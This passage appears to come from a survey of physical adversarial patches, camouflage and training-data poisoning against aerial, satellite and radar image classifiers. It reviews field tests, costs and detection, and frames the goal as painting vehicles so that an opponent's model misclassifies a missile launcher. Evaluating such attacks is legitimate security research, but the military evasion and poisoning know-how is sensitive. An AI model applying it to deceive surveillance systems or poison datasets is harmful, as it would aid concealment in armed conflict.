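These success rates are for views the attacker had not seen. The new formula gains an average of 19.49 percentage points over matching direction alone, but more than half of that comes from the small network, and the gain on the other three averages about 11 points. The ten real photographs seem to have mattered more than the formula, since plain gradient matching already reached 82.4 percent on ResNet-18 with them. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) also found that poisons made from several photographs of an object work better than poisons made from one. They succeeded on 49.56 percent of unseen photographs of the object,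 an improvement of over 16 percent, although the victim retrained only the last layer.

To test changes in background and light, Chen and colleagues photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from various angles in two different scenes. The attacker received ten photographs from each scene and poisoned 0.5 percent of a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with changes of up to 8/255. The attack succeeded on 54.92 percent of the remaining photographs, compared with none when the training set was clean. Those photographs came from the same two scenes, so the result shows that the attack works from new angles under familiar light, but not whether it works under light the attacker never sampled.

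The attacker could not replace real photographs with digital variations. When Chen and colleagues randomly altered the known photographs of the car while making ordinary gradient-matching poisons, the success rate fell. They think the poisons wasted some of their effect on variations that never occur, and conclude that digital transformations differ fundamentally from physical ones. The test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because shifting or flipping a photograph can't show the far side of a car, but a 3D renderer can, and rendered views were good enough for designing Athalye's turtle.

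Preparing for the wrong conditions also weakened an attack on ResNet-18 in another test. The attack succeeded 90.1 percent of the time when attacker and victim both used random crops and flips, and 79.4 percent when neither did. When only the victim used them, it succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, and when only the attacker did, 33.6 percent. A painter who guesses wrongly about the opponent's camera might similarly do worse than one who makes fewer assumptions.

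Success also depended on the surrogate network. Poisons made on VGG11 succeeded against three other networks 61 to 80 percent of the time, while those made on ResNet-18, the usual choice in this research, succeeded against other networks only 10 to 41 percent of the time.

### What a painted poison would have to add

The poisons in Chen's study never passed through a camera, yet JPEG compression of the training pictures alone cut their success rate on ResNet-18 from 90.13 to 0.07 percent. The compression also lowered the network's accuracy from 92.0 to 83.6 percent. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* uses real objects as triggers but also does not test physical poisons.

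A painted poison would have to work even though the appearance of both the poisons and the target varies. The owner could easily account for the target's variation by photographing the launcher from all sides in any weather. It is still unclear whether photographs of the painted trucks would push a network's weights in the intended direction. Researchers could test this before training anything by photographing a painted object under conditions not used in its design and calculating $\mathcal{B}$ from the photographs. A value near 1 would mean that the poison had not survived being photographed.

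If some alignment survived, researchers would still have to train a network other than the surrogate and test whether it makes the chosen error on photographs of an unpainted launcher. They would need to compare trucks carrying the optimized pattern with plain trucks and with trucks carrying a random pattern of equal contrast, because a random pattern might cause the same error. In Du's computer tests, patches of random colors lowered objectness scores by 22 to 51 percent.

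## Did optimized patterns still work when printed and filmed from the air?

Several teams have printed optimized patterns, put them on or near objects, and photographed them from above. They tested whether a pattern still affected a finished detector as designed after the printer, light, distance and camera had altered it. These were all evasion tests, so they can't show whether a printed pattern would poison a model. But a painted poison must at least keep its designed effect through the same changes, because a photograph that has lost that effect is unlikely to push a network's weights in the intended direction.

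Two early field tests used full-size vehicles and reached opposite results.

### A street and a car park

Du and colleagues photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 meters up, and a car park from a drone at 60 meters. They used most of the 843 street pictures and 565 car park pictures to design the patches, so they tailored each patch to its test site. They also knew everything about the detector, including its weights.

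Their program pasted the patch into these pictures at roughly the size the printed version would appear, then optimized it with the random variations and the two penalties described earlier.

The team tried two designs, both printed on coated paper. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 meters. The ground patch consisted of three strips, each 3.2 meters long and 20 centimeters wide, which surrounded a car on three sides. A driver could park inside the strips without altering the car. The team filmed a gray, a white and a blue car with and without the patches.

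They measured the effect by dividing a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch reduced the detector's confidence to a quarter of its original level.

| Site | Car | Patch | Light | Car's motion | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Gray | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.251 |
| Street, 40 m | Gray | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.255 |
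| Street, 40 m | Gray | Roof | Both | Moving | 0.343 |
| Street, 40 m | Gray | Ground | Sun | Parked | 0.429 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.285 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.197 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Both | Moving | 0.286 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Ground | Sun | Parked | 0.748 |
| Car park, 60 m | Gray | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.509 |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.208 |
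| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.746 |

The team tested both the roof patch and the ground strips on two cars, and the patch worked better on each. On the street, shade made the patch more effective on the white car but made no difference on the gray one. In the car park, the only strong result came from the one car in the shade. Shade may not be the reason, because that car was also the only blue one, and the detector's confidence in it was lower even before the team added the patch.

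The team did not film any cars with random printed patterns, so the field results can only be compared with its computer tests. In those tests, without simulated weather, random colors on the roof lowered scores by 29 percent on the street and 51 percent in the car park. The printed roof patches did much better on the street, lowering scores by 66 to 80 percent. In the car park, they lowered scores by 79 percent on the blue car, 49 percent on the gray one and 25 percent on the white one, so the gray and white cars' results were no better than those of the simulated random colors. The street results are therefore good evidence that an optimized pattern can survive printing and a distance of 40 meters, but the evidence from the car park, filmed by drone at 60 meters, rests on one car.

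Very little of the printed detail can have reached the detector. The roof patch had 200 by 160 cells, each about 6 millimeters wide, while the detector's training images have pixels 15 centimeters wide. If the cars appeared at about the same size as those in the training images, the whole patch covered roughly 8 by 6 pixels. The patch's effect on the street probably came from a few broad areas of color.

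### A Jeep in the Mojave

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, by Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at RAND, describes a harder test. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler among cabins, Joshua trees and clouds of dust on a property in Kern County, California, while a drone followed and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 meters).

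The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes image regions and then classifies each one. One had been trained only on everyday photographs. The team had fine-tuned the other three on overhead images: xView satellite images in which each pixel is 30 centimeters wide on the ground, the aerial car pictures that Du and colleagues used, and drone photographs of a Humvee from an earlier RAND project. For each version, the team designed one patch 160 pixels wide and another 320 pixels wide.

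These patches worked on a computer. The table gives the detectors' average precision, from 0 to 1. It leaves out the version without fine-tuning, which scored 0.00 on overhead pictures even without a patch.

| Detector fine-tuned on | No patch | Random patch, 160 pixels | Optimized patch, 160 pixels | Random patch, 320 pixels | Optimized patch, 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
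| Aerial car pictures | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

For the main field test, the team printed two patches on matte paper, each 4 feet (1.2 meters) square. They fixed patches to the Jeep's roof and laid some on the ground along its route. They also tried smaller prints on office paper and fabric. After running all four detectors on the footage, they found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

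They then checked whether they had made a mistake. In close-up phone photographs of the prints, the detector found objects that weren't there, as it had on the computer, and it found nothing in a photograph of a white wall. In phone photographs of prints attached to the Jeep, the false detections stopped. A digital patch pasted into a frame from the desert worked. The printed patches therefore failed because of something about their size or lighting in the scene, not because of a flaw in the patches themselves or the desert background.

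### Why the two tests disagree

The RAND team suspects that size was the problem. In an xView picture, each pixel covers 30 centimeters of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide covers 48 meters. The team printed it 1.2 meters wide, 40 times smaller. Its width in pixels in the video depends on the drone's camera. If that was the small camera from the earlier example, with pictures 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 3.3 centimeters from 122 meters up. Shrinking the picture to the 1,920 pixels of the RAND video raises that to about 7 centimeters, so the sheet would have been about 18 pixels wide in the video instead of 160.

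Much smaller changes were enough to make a digital patch fail. In one example, resizing either the patch or the picture to 89.5 percent stopped the patch from working. The team's design method can randomly vary scale, rotation and brightness, but they turned this off for every patch except one. They designed that patch with random scaling by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and it worked no better. This is weak evidence against random scaling, because that range prepares a patch to be between 80 and 320 pixels wide. If the estimate of 18 pixels is about right, the printed patch was far smaller.

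Du's patches may have been even smaller in the detector's input, at roughly 8 pixels across, but the program had designed them at that size. The mismatch between designed and filmed size seems to have mattered more than the size itself.

The tests differed in other ways too.

| | Du and colleagues | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 40 and 60 meters | Mostly 122 meters |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
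| Pictures used for the design | The same street and car park | Other collections, of other places |
| Random variation during design | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise | Size only, for one patch |
| Goal of the patch | Lower the objectness score of cars | Raise the detector's overall error |
| Measure in the field | Average objectness score | Frames in which the patch visibly worked |

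The last row could explain part of the disagreement. A patch that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.70 has a ratio of 0.74 in Du's table, but the box stays on the screen, so someone checking frames for missing or false boxes might record no effect.

No one has run an experiment that would separate these explanations, such as flying Du's patches at 122 meters or printing RAND's at the 48 meters the team designed them for, which would be impractical on a Jeep. The RAND team also notes that it had little computing time, that its detectors were only loosely suited to the desert, and that its satellite detector scored 0.05 on a benchmark where the organizers' basic model reached 0.22. The result shows that a patch that works on a computer can fail completely outdoors, but it is weak evidence that a well-sized patch would fail too.

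Du's team knew the camera and the flight height before designing its patterns, but a truck's owner would find it hard to get the pattern size right because the opponent picks both.

### One field experiment, reported twice

Woo and Lee, writing in June 2026, describe field tests on a street from 40 meters and in a car park from 60 meters, with gray, white and blue cars. The text reads as if they ran these tests themselves, but the tests are Du's, so the two papers report only one field experiment. The caption of the results table cites Du's paper, and all eleven score ratios are identical to Du's. Woo and Lee's frame counts, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, are the sums of Du's frames with and without patches (4,699 plus 526, and 1,084 plus 1,042).

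For new computer tests, Woo and Lee designed fresh patches against the same kind of detector and compared placing them on the roof, around three sides of the car, and along two sides only. They designed each patch with and without simulated weather and included random patterns for comparison. The table gives the average reduction in objectness score and the detector's average precision, which was 56.2% without a patch.

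| Placement | Patch | Cut in objectness score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | Designed without weather | 72.6% | 6.0 |
| Roof | Designed with weather | 53.8% | 4.1 |
| Roof | Random | 29.1% | 20.0 |
| Around three sides | Designed without weather | 85.5% | 7.5 |
| Around three sides | Designed with weather | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| Around three sides | Random | 20.7% | 27.3 |
| Along two sides | Designed without weather | 67.4% | 10.9 |
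| Along two sides | Designed with weather | 66.5% | 5.5 |
| Along two sides | Random | 15.7% | 39.7 |

Strips around the car worked best in the computer tests, as they had in Du's, but the roof patch worked best in Du's field test. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which a computer can control perfectly but a person laying paper on a street can't. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, painting the vehicle should work better than painting the ground next to it.

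Woo and Lee conclude, as Du's team did, that simulating weather during design doesn't help. Their table supports this by objectness score but not by average precision, which was lower with the weather-trained patch in all three placements, meaning that the detector did worse. It was also lower in all three when they tested the patches on images with simulated weather. The two measures may disagree because a car's score can drop a long way and still stay above those of the detector's false alarms, while smaller drops on more cars can lower average precision more. It is still unclear whether designing patches for weather helps.

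They also varied the penalty for abrupt color changes, using the strips around the car.

| Strength of the smoothness penalty | Cut in objectness score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2% |
| 1 | 80.8% |
| 2.5 | 79.4% |
| 5.5 | 72.5% |
| 20 | 53.5% |
| 40 | 47.2% |

With no penalty, the program could choose any pattern, including a smooth one, but it still produced a poor one, probably because it optimized fine detail that disappears when the strip shrinks to fit the picture. At the strongest setting, the strips were almost a single color, yet they cut the score by more than twice as much as strips of random colors. Some of the patches' effect therefore comes from their overall color, which a camera preserves well. That would help a poison much less if it had to carry a precise signal.

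### Newer detectors, smaller models

The YOLOv3 detector Du used dates from 2018, and later detectors have proved harder to fool. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) attacked ten detectors that find aircraft in overhead pictures. They designed a separate patch for each detector and placed it either on the aircraft or beside it. The table shows each detector's average precision under attack as a percentage of its score on unaltered pictures.

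| Detector | Random noise on the aircraft | Optimized patch on the aircraft | Optimized patch beside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 64.5 |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 62.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 30.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 57.9 |

With a patch on the aircraft, YOLOv2's precision collapsed, while YOLOv5x and Swin Transformer, the newest designs in the table, kept about three quarters of theirs. The attacker had full access to each detector, so these figures are close to the best this attack method can do.

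Lian and colleagues also reduced the patches from 150 to 50 cells on each side, or from 22,500 cells to 2,500. This barely changed the attack's strength against most detectors. They kept the coarser version because they expected simple patterns to lose less when photographed. The result is encouraging for a painter with room for only a few broad patches of paint.

Their physical tests were modest. They first photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in an existing aerial picture. They then photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances. The detector often missed the aircraft in the examples they show, but they give no overall success rate, and they did not photograph any patches from an aircraft or drone.

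Other recent work also relies on scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) presents a pattern that covers a whole car. The researchers tested it in a driving simulator, with cameras up to 60 degrees above the horizon, and printed it on 1:24 scale model cars. A scale model photographed from close up can fill as many pixels as a real car seen from far away. But the light crosses a few meters of air at most, and the paint, sunlight and camera movement all differ from those of a real flight.

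Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used the same technique in the most careful of the recent tests, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed a 2-meter-wide decal for the flat top of a vehicle, using images of a simulated city. They then tested it on four detectors, including YOLOv8, and seven segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For each success rate, they also measured how often the network failed when the vehicle carried an unoptimized decal of the same size.

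YOLOv8 missed 6.3 percent of the vehicles it had found without a decal when they carried the optimized decal, and 3.7 percent when they carried the plain one. None of the four detectors had a larger gap, even though the researchers had full access to one of them. They attributed between half and nine tenths of the detectors' failures to having any object of that size on the vehicle. Some segmentation networks were far more vulnerable, and the worst failed on 76.8 percent of vehicles with the optimized decal and 17.3 percent with the plain one.

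Height had a strong effect. The table shows how often the decal fooled one segmentation network, SegFormer-B0, from almost directly overhead.

| Simulated height | Success rate | Number of views |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% | 68 |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% | 55 |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% | 60 |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% | 55 |

Viewing angle mattered nearly as much as height. The success rate was 28.9 percent within 10 degrees of vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with rates between 10.8 and 17.4 percent. The images show only three vehicles, so the exact rates could differ for others. But the steep decline with height fits both RAND's failure at 122 meters and Du's weaker results in the car park than on the street.

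Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them with and without it, indoors and on a driveway. They worked out each photograph's equivalent height from the size of the model in the picture. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle every time, both with and without the decal. The decal hid a vehicle only once, in a photograph equivalent to a height below 19 meters.

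From 21 failures in 21 trials, they calculate that the true success rate is below 13.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx0.133$$

They point out that this doesn't rule out the 12.1 percent that their simulation predicted for such views, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the decal. The limit may even be too low, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent when they come from only seven camera positions. If each position counted once, the formula would give a limit of about 35 percent.

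They also cite the RAND study and Woo and Lee as independent studies that found the same gap between computer and field results, but only the RAND study is independent of Du's data.

In the most recent test with a flying drone, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026, *VFACamou*) printed a pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer outdoors at varying distances, poses and viewpoints. They ran five detectors, including YOLOv8, on the video and counted a frame as a success if the detector missed the person. They chart the success rates and describe the effect as strong, but they mention no flight with ordinary clothes, so we don't know how often the detectors would have missed the person anyway.

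In their simulations, success depended heavily on the detector. A pattern they designed on Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93.0 percent of cases, from YOLOv8 in 66.1 percent and from the newer YOLOv9 in 56.3 percent. A pattern designed on YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLOv9 in only 13.6 percent. When they stopped varying the person's size during design, the success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 93.0 to 59.0 percent, which supports the RAND team's suspicion about size. However, the simulated camera was only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizon, so it showed people nearly from the side, a very different view from that of a satellite or a drone overhead.

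### What a practical design costs

Printers have limited colors, a vehicle's roof has limited flat space, and troops may not want to drive something that looks like television static. Shrestha and colleagues added such restrictions to the design program one after another and measured how much less effective the patterns became. The first restriction removed detail too fine for the camera, the second favored smooth areas, the third limited the colors, and the fourth kept the decal close to an ordinary-looking cargo design.

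With a decal 1.2 meters wide, the success rate on SegFormer-B0 was 4.2 percent without restrictions and 0.1 percent with all four restrictions, which cut the number of values the program could set from 196,608 to 378. With a decal 2 meters wide, the rate from nearly overhead fell from 55.5 to 22.3 percent, even though the program had twice as many steps to design the restricted version. An ordinary-looking design could therefore work on the larger decal, but with less than half the success rate of an unrestricted one.

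The printer's limited colors were not the main reason the patterns lost effectiveness. The team printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and found that the results were about 46 percent less vivid than the colors they had requested. They then had the program design three decals with these measured colors and three with an idealized set, keeping every other restriction in place. The decals in measured colors did better against three of the six ordinary segmentation networks. They did worse against two of the four detectors and against a segmentation network that takes its classes from a text description. For the other networks, the difference was too small to tell which set did better.

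The specific hues mattered more than the number of colors or their vividness. The team made three random palettes with as many colors as the printer's set and about the same brightness and vividness, but different hues. The palettes' success rates were 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent. Nobody knows why some hues work better. An army's standard greens and browns might work well or poorly, and a painter restricted to them would have to test them on a surrogate model to find out.

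Patterns lost the most effectiveness when a single design had to work everywhere. Shrestha and colleagues designed a separate decal for each of 24 simulated views from nearly overhead, then compared these with decals that had to work on every vehicle, at every height and in every position.

| Decal | Success rate | Vehicle pixels lost outside the decal |
|---|---|---|
| One for all views, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |
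| One for all views, unrestricted | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| One per view, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| One per view, unrestricted | 100% | 47.0% |

The last column shows how much of the uncovered part of the vehicle the network stopped recognizing. A decal made for one view made the network miss up to half of that area, while a decal made for all views had little effect beyond the area it covered.

The upper two rows resemble the situation of a truck's owner, and the lower two that of a poisoner who edits files. The test measured evasion, so the losses between rows won't be the same for a poison, but they suggest how much an attack's strength can depend on fitting each picture separately.

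Yan and colleagues added a penalty that pulls their clothing pattern toward common military colors such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban gray. The penalty raised the pattern's color similarity to its surroundings from 64 to 75 percent, but they don't report how it changed the success rate.

### Can the patch itself give the vehicle away?

A patch that hides a vehicle may still draw attention to it. RAND's digital patches made the detectors report many objects inside the patch, and the team notes that fixing such a patch to a Jeep would make little sense for hiding it. The detector might stop reporting the Jeep but report several other objects there, which would show an operator where to look. Du's patches weren't designed to do this, since the program lowered every objectness score in the picture, including any on the patch.

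A defender can also search for patches directly. Woo and Lee suggest looking for unusual patterns on vehicle surfaces, and for objects that a detector reports in one video frame and loses in the next. Many existing defenses look for small areas with dense, sharp texture. Smooth decals in ordinary colors are weaker, but Shrestha and colleagues suspect they would be harder to find that way. They didn't test a defense.

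A conspicuous pattern doesn't hurt the poisoner during labeling, since the truck still gets its true label. But a team that screens its training pictures for patches could remove the poison before training by dropping those pictures or blanking out the pattern. Oddly painted trucks might also make the opponent wonder why someone had painted them that way, a risk the poisoner doesn't face when editing image files with changes of 8/255.

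## Could a pattern on the ground be seen in enough detail from orbit?

The roof patch that Du and colleagues tested on a street measured 1.19 by 0.84 meters. At 1 centimeter of ground per pixel, the patch would be about 120 pixels long. At 30 centimeters per pixel, it would cover about 4 by 3 pixels, and a car would cover about 15 by 6. Airbus gives 30 centimeters as the pixel width of its Pléiades Neo satellites, which are among the sharpest in commercial service.

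The sheet would rarely fill 4 by 3 whole pixels, because its edges rarely line up with the pixel grid. Usually only about six pixels lie wholly on the paper, and the rest mix paper with car roof. The satellite measures color in pixels 1.2 meters wide, each as wide as the sheet is long. From the 32,000 cells that Du's team printed, it would record roughly one average color and a few shades of brightness. To show the sheet in 8 by 6 pixels, which is about what the detector probably had in the street test, a satellite would need pixels 15 centimeters wide.

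A larger print of the same design overcomes this limit only if its cells are larger too. Shrestha and colleagues therefore had their design program remove detail too fine for the camera to capture.

### What fits on a car, a truck and a roof

The table shows how much room different surfaces have for a pattern at 30 centimeters per pixel. The last column counts cells two pixels wide because, in the earlier estimate for Pléiades, one-pixel stripes kept 16 percent of their contrast and two-pixel stripes kept 63 percent.

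| Surface | Size | Pixels | Room for two-pixel cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du's printed sheet | 1.19 × 0.84 m | 4 × 3 | 2 |
| Car | 4.5 × 1.8 m | 15 × 6 | About 20 |
| Truck roof | 8 × 2.5 m | 27 × 8 | About 50 |
| Warehouse roof | 60 × 30 m | 200 × 100 | 5,000 |

A car or truck could carry a few bold blocks, while a warehouse roof, a parking lot or a set of ground markings could carry a more detailed pattern. The coarser patches that Lian and colleagues tested, with 2,500 cells each, would fit in a square 30 meters on a side.

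However, the large surfaces often belong to the wrong kind of object. To get a launcher classified as a truck, the owner would usually have to paint trucks, which have room for about 50 cells each. A painted warehouse gets the label "building", or no label if the opponent's model detects only vehicles.

A detector can still learn from unlabeled ground in its training pictures. Cheng's team put colored squares in the background, and the detector then overlooked objects that carried the square. But each square was 30 pixels wide, which is 9 meters at this resolution and longer than the truck roof in the table. A square that size would fit on the ground in the training pictures but not on the truck later.

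### A patch pasted into real satellite pictures

Czaja and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of adversarial examples for visible-light satellite images. They attacked a classifier that assigns a whole scene to one of 63 classes, such as "hospital" or "crop field". Their images came from Functional Map of the World, a public collection of over a million images that often shows the same place on several dates.

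That let them use real changes in season and light where other designers use simulated ones. They looked for the patch $r$ that solves

$$\min_r\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} J\big(t_i(x_i)\oplus t_i(r),\,\ell\big)+\text{penalties}$$

Here $t_i(x_i)$ is the satellite's $i$-th picture of the place and $t_i(r)$ is the patch scaled to that picture's pixel size. The sign $\oplus$ means the patch covers the middle of the picture, and $J$ measures how far the classifier is from the chosen wrong class $\ell$. The penalties keep the patch fairly close to the scene's colors and edges, so it stands out less.

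The patches were squares 30, 40 or 50 meters on a side, made of half-meter cells. The researchers tested them on 66 places with at least eight usable pictures each, aiming for four wrong classes. They designed each patch using either the first picture of a place or the first four.

| Patch width | Pictures used for the design | Chosen wrong class | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1 | 11.9% | 38.1% |
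| 40 m | 1 | 15.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 m | 1 | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 30 m | 4 | 31.3% | 51.7% |
| 40 m | 4 | 44.5% | 61.5% |
| 50 m | 4 | 53.1% | 67.3% |

Larger patches worked better, and so did patches that covered more pixels of the classifier's input. The software shrinks every scene to 229 by 229 pixels, so a 50-meter patch shows up well in a picture of a small building but poorly in one of a stadium or shopping mall. The satellite's resolution therefore sets only an upper limit on the detail a network receives.

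The gain from designing a patch on four pictures may not carry over to new ones. The reported rates appear to cover every picture of a place, including those used for the design. If a place has eight pictures and a patch works only on the ones it was designed for, the rate would be 50 percent with four design pictures and 12.5 percent with one. The measured rates are close to these figures, so many of the patches may have failed on pictures they hadn't been fitted to. Places with more than eight pictures would lower both figures, and the paper doesn't give separate rates for design pictures and new ones. In one example, a patch made the classifier call a helipad an office building but had no effect on a second picture that looked almost identical.

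The simulation also left out most of the imaging chain. The program scaled the patch to each picture but didn't apply the haze, blur and sensor noise that had affected the rest of the scene. It treated the ground as flat and ignored shadows. It also gave the patch perfectly clean edges, with every pixel belonging wholly to the patch or wholly to the scene. The researchers kept only pictures with the sun at least 60 degrees above the horizon, little cloud, and a viewing angle within 30 degrees of vertical. The simulation did include small shifts in the patch's position from one picture to the next, because pictures of the same place don't line up exactly.

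The study was done with full access to the classifier and included no plain or random square for comparison. An opaque square 50 meters wide can hide much of a building, which may explain many of the errors in the "any wrong class" column.

### Paint that a satellite takes for cloud

Du and colleagues' attack on a cloud detector overcomes coarse pixels by using an enormous pattern. The detector copies CloudScout, a published design tailored to PhiSat-1, a small European Space Agency satellite. It decides whether a scene about 10 kilometers wide is cloudy. The team's copy classified 95 percent of ordinary scenes correctly.

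The detector uses three of Sentinel-2's 13 bands: coastal aerosol (a deep blue), blue, and near infrared, which people can't see. A normal color picture uses red, green and blue. Only blue is in both sets, so a painter has some freedom to create a surface that the detector classifies as cloud but a person sees as terrain.

The team's measurements turned each of the 80 paints into a list of 13 numbers, $c_q$, one for each band. Each cell of the pattern is a mixture

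$$p=\sum_{q=1}^{80} w_q\,c_q,\qquad w_q\ge 0,\quad \sum_q w_q=1$$

where $w_q$ is the share of paint $q$. This describes small areas of different paints lying side by side within a pixel better than it describes paints stirred together in a can, which don't average so neatly.

The program then chose the shares to minimize

$$L=-\sum_k \log f(D_k)\;+\;\alpha\,\Phi\;+\;\beta\,\big\|P^{\text{vis}}-T^{\text{vis}}\big\|_2$$

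$D_k$ is a clear scene with the pattern pasted into it, and $f(D_k)$ is the detector's confidence that the scene is cloudy. $\Phi$ is the non-printability score from the discussion of paint, which favors single paints over mixtures. The last term compares the pattern $P$ with a piece of real terrain $T$ in the red, green and blue bands only. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third terms count.

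The team designed the patterns on 2,000 clear scenes and tested them on 400 others.

| Pattern | Scenes still recognized as clear | Average confidence in "cloudy" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5% |
| Mixtures of paint, no camouflage | 12% | 83% |
| Mixtures of paint, blended into hills | 14% | 80% |
| Mixtures of paint, blended into desert | 25% | 73% |
| Close to single paints, no camouflage | 19% | 75% |
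| Close to single paints, blended into hills | 28% | 70% |
| Close to single paints, blended into desert | 37% | 61% |

Camouflage weakened the attack by 2 to 18 percentage points, and by more in the desert than in the hills. Even the most restricted pattern caused the detector to misclassify most clear scenes. The attack nearly failed when the detector used all 13 bands. Enlarging the network while keeping three bands helped much less, and the larger detectors still recognized only 25 and 38 percent of the clear scenes.

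The pattern measured 100 by 100 pixels, which at 20 meters per pixel is a square 2 kilometers on a side, about 4 percent of the scene. It cut the share of scenes the detector recognized to 19 percent. Dividing the same area into four squares, each 1 kilometer wide, made the pattern much less effective, and the detector recognized 62 percent of the scenes when the squares were close together and 87 percent when they were far apart.

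The team says it didn't test the pattern outdoors because it couldn't build something that large on an academic budget, and it had neither control over a satellite nor precise knowledge of how one operated. It notes that some airports and solar farms are larger than 4 square kilometers. The team's simulation randomly rotated and moved the pattern and varied its brightness, but did not specifically model the air between the ground and the satellite.

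Such a pattern might also appear in too few training images to work as a poison. The team built its detector from a public catalog of 513 Sentinel-2 scenes from many parts of the world, each cut into four. Poisoning one percent of the pieces would mean getting the pattern into about 20 of them, and a catalog spread so widely might include any one site once or not at all.

### No test from a real satellite

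Du and colleagues were mainly concerned with satellite images, but they used no satellite in their street and car park tests. A year later, Lian and colleagues wrote that physical attacks on satellite and aerial pictures had received little study. A search of a large preprint archive in late 2026 found no experiment in which a satellite photographed an optimized pattern. The search didn't cover news reports or the wider web.

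Every figure for satellites in this section therefore comes from a pattern that a program added to finished images. Such a pattern avoids the contrast, sharpness and color losses that a real pattern on the ground would undergo when imaged from orbit, and these losses are severe for small patterns.

### Radar

Many satellites make images with radar instead of light. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses, collects the echoes from many points along its path, and combines them into a picture. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies ICEYE and Capella Space were operating 48 and seven radar satellites, respectively, in June 2025.

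The strength of a radar echo depends on a surface's shape, angle, roughness and material. The color of ordinary paint makes almost no difference, so a pattern designed for a camera would disappear. An attacker targeting radar has to add objects, usually corner reflectors. Each has three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the corner of a box, and send a pulse back toward its source. A reflector 30 centimeters wide appears as a bright spot even when it fills only about one pixel, so the attacker can use well-placed dots instead of fine detail.

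Lemeire and colleagues simulated four such reflectors on and around military vehicles. The vehicles came from MSTAR, a set of real radar pictures the US military collected in the 1990s from a few kilometers away, with 30-centimeter pixels. Their program calculated what the reflectors would add to each picture and searched for the positions and tilts that most often caused a wrong answer. Because an attacker wouldn't know the radar's viewing direction, the program averaged over many directions, much as designers of printed patterns do.

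The reflectors caused a wrong answer for 69.1 percent of the pictures that the classifier had recognized without them. Reflectors in random places, pointing in four directions at right angles, did so for only 7.4 percent, so placement mattered far more than the presence of bright dots. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 percent, and three lowered it to 40.7 percent. When the attacker knew the radar's exact direction, the rate with one reflector was as high as 99.2 percent, but the researchers tested it only on the picture it was designed for.

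The simulation left out echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors, and it showed reflectors even where the vehicle would block them. The researchers also had to choose how bright a reflector would look, because the MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale. They state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on this kind of radar. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023), which adds false objects near the target, and *SAR-PATT* (2024), which describes its attack as physical, also rely on simulation.

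So far, radar classifiers have been poisoned by editing files. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) made barely visible changes to background pixels in the MSTAR training pictures. The trained classifier scored 99.86 percent on test pictures with the same changes and 82.18 percent on clean ones, because it had learned to rely on the background. A reflector beside a vehicle might supply a similar false clue, but its brightness would change with the radar's direction, whereas a digital edit can look the same in every file.

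The one measured experiment with physical reflectors and poisoned training data took place indoors. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) used aluminum plates 2 or 4 inches wide as a backdoor's trigger, taping them to a person making hand gestures in front of a small radar. With a poisoning rate of 40 percent, the classifier mistook a push for a pull in 84 percent of tests when the person wore a plate, and its accuracy on clean gestures stayed at about 95 percent. The attack worked in a classroom even though the clean training data came from a hallway, and it worked at angles missing from the training data. Hiding the plate under clothing barely reduced the success rate.

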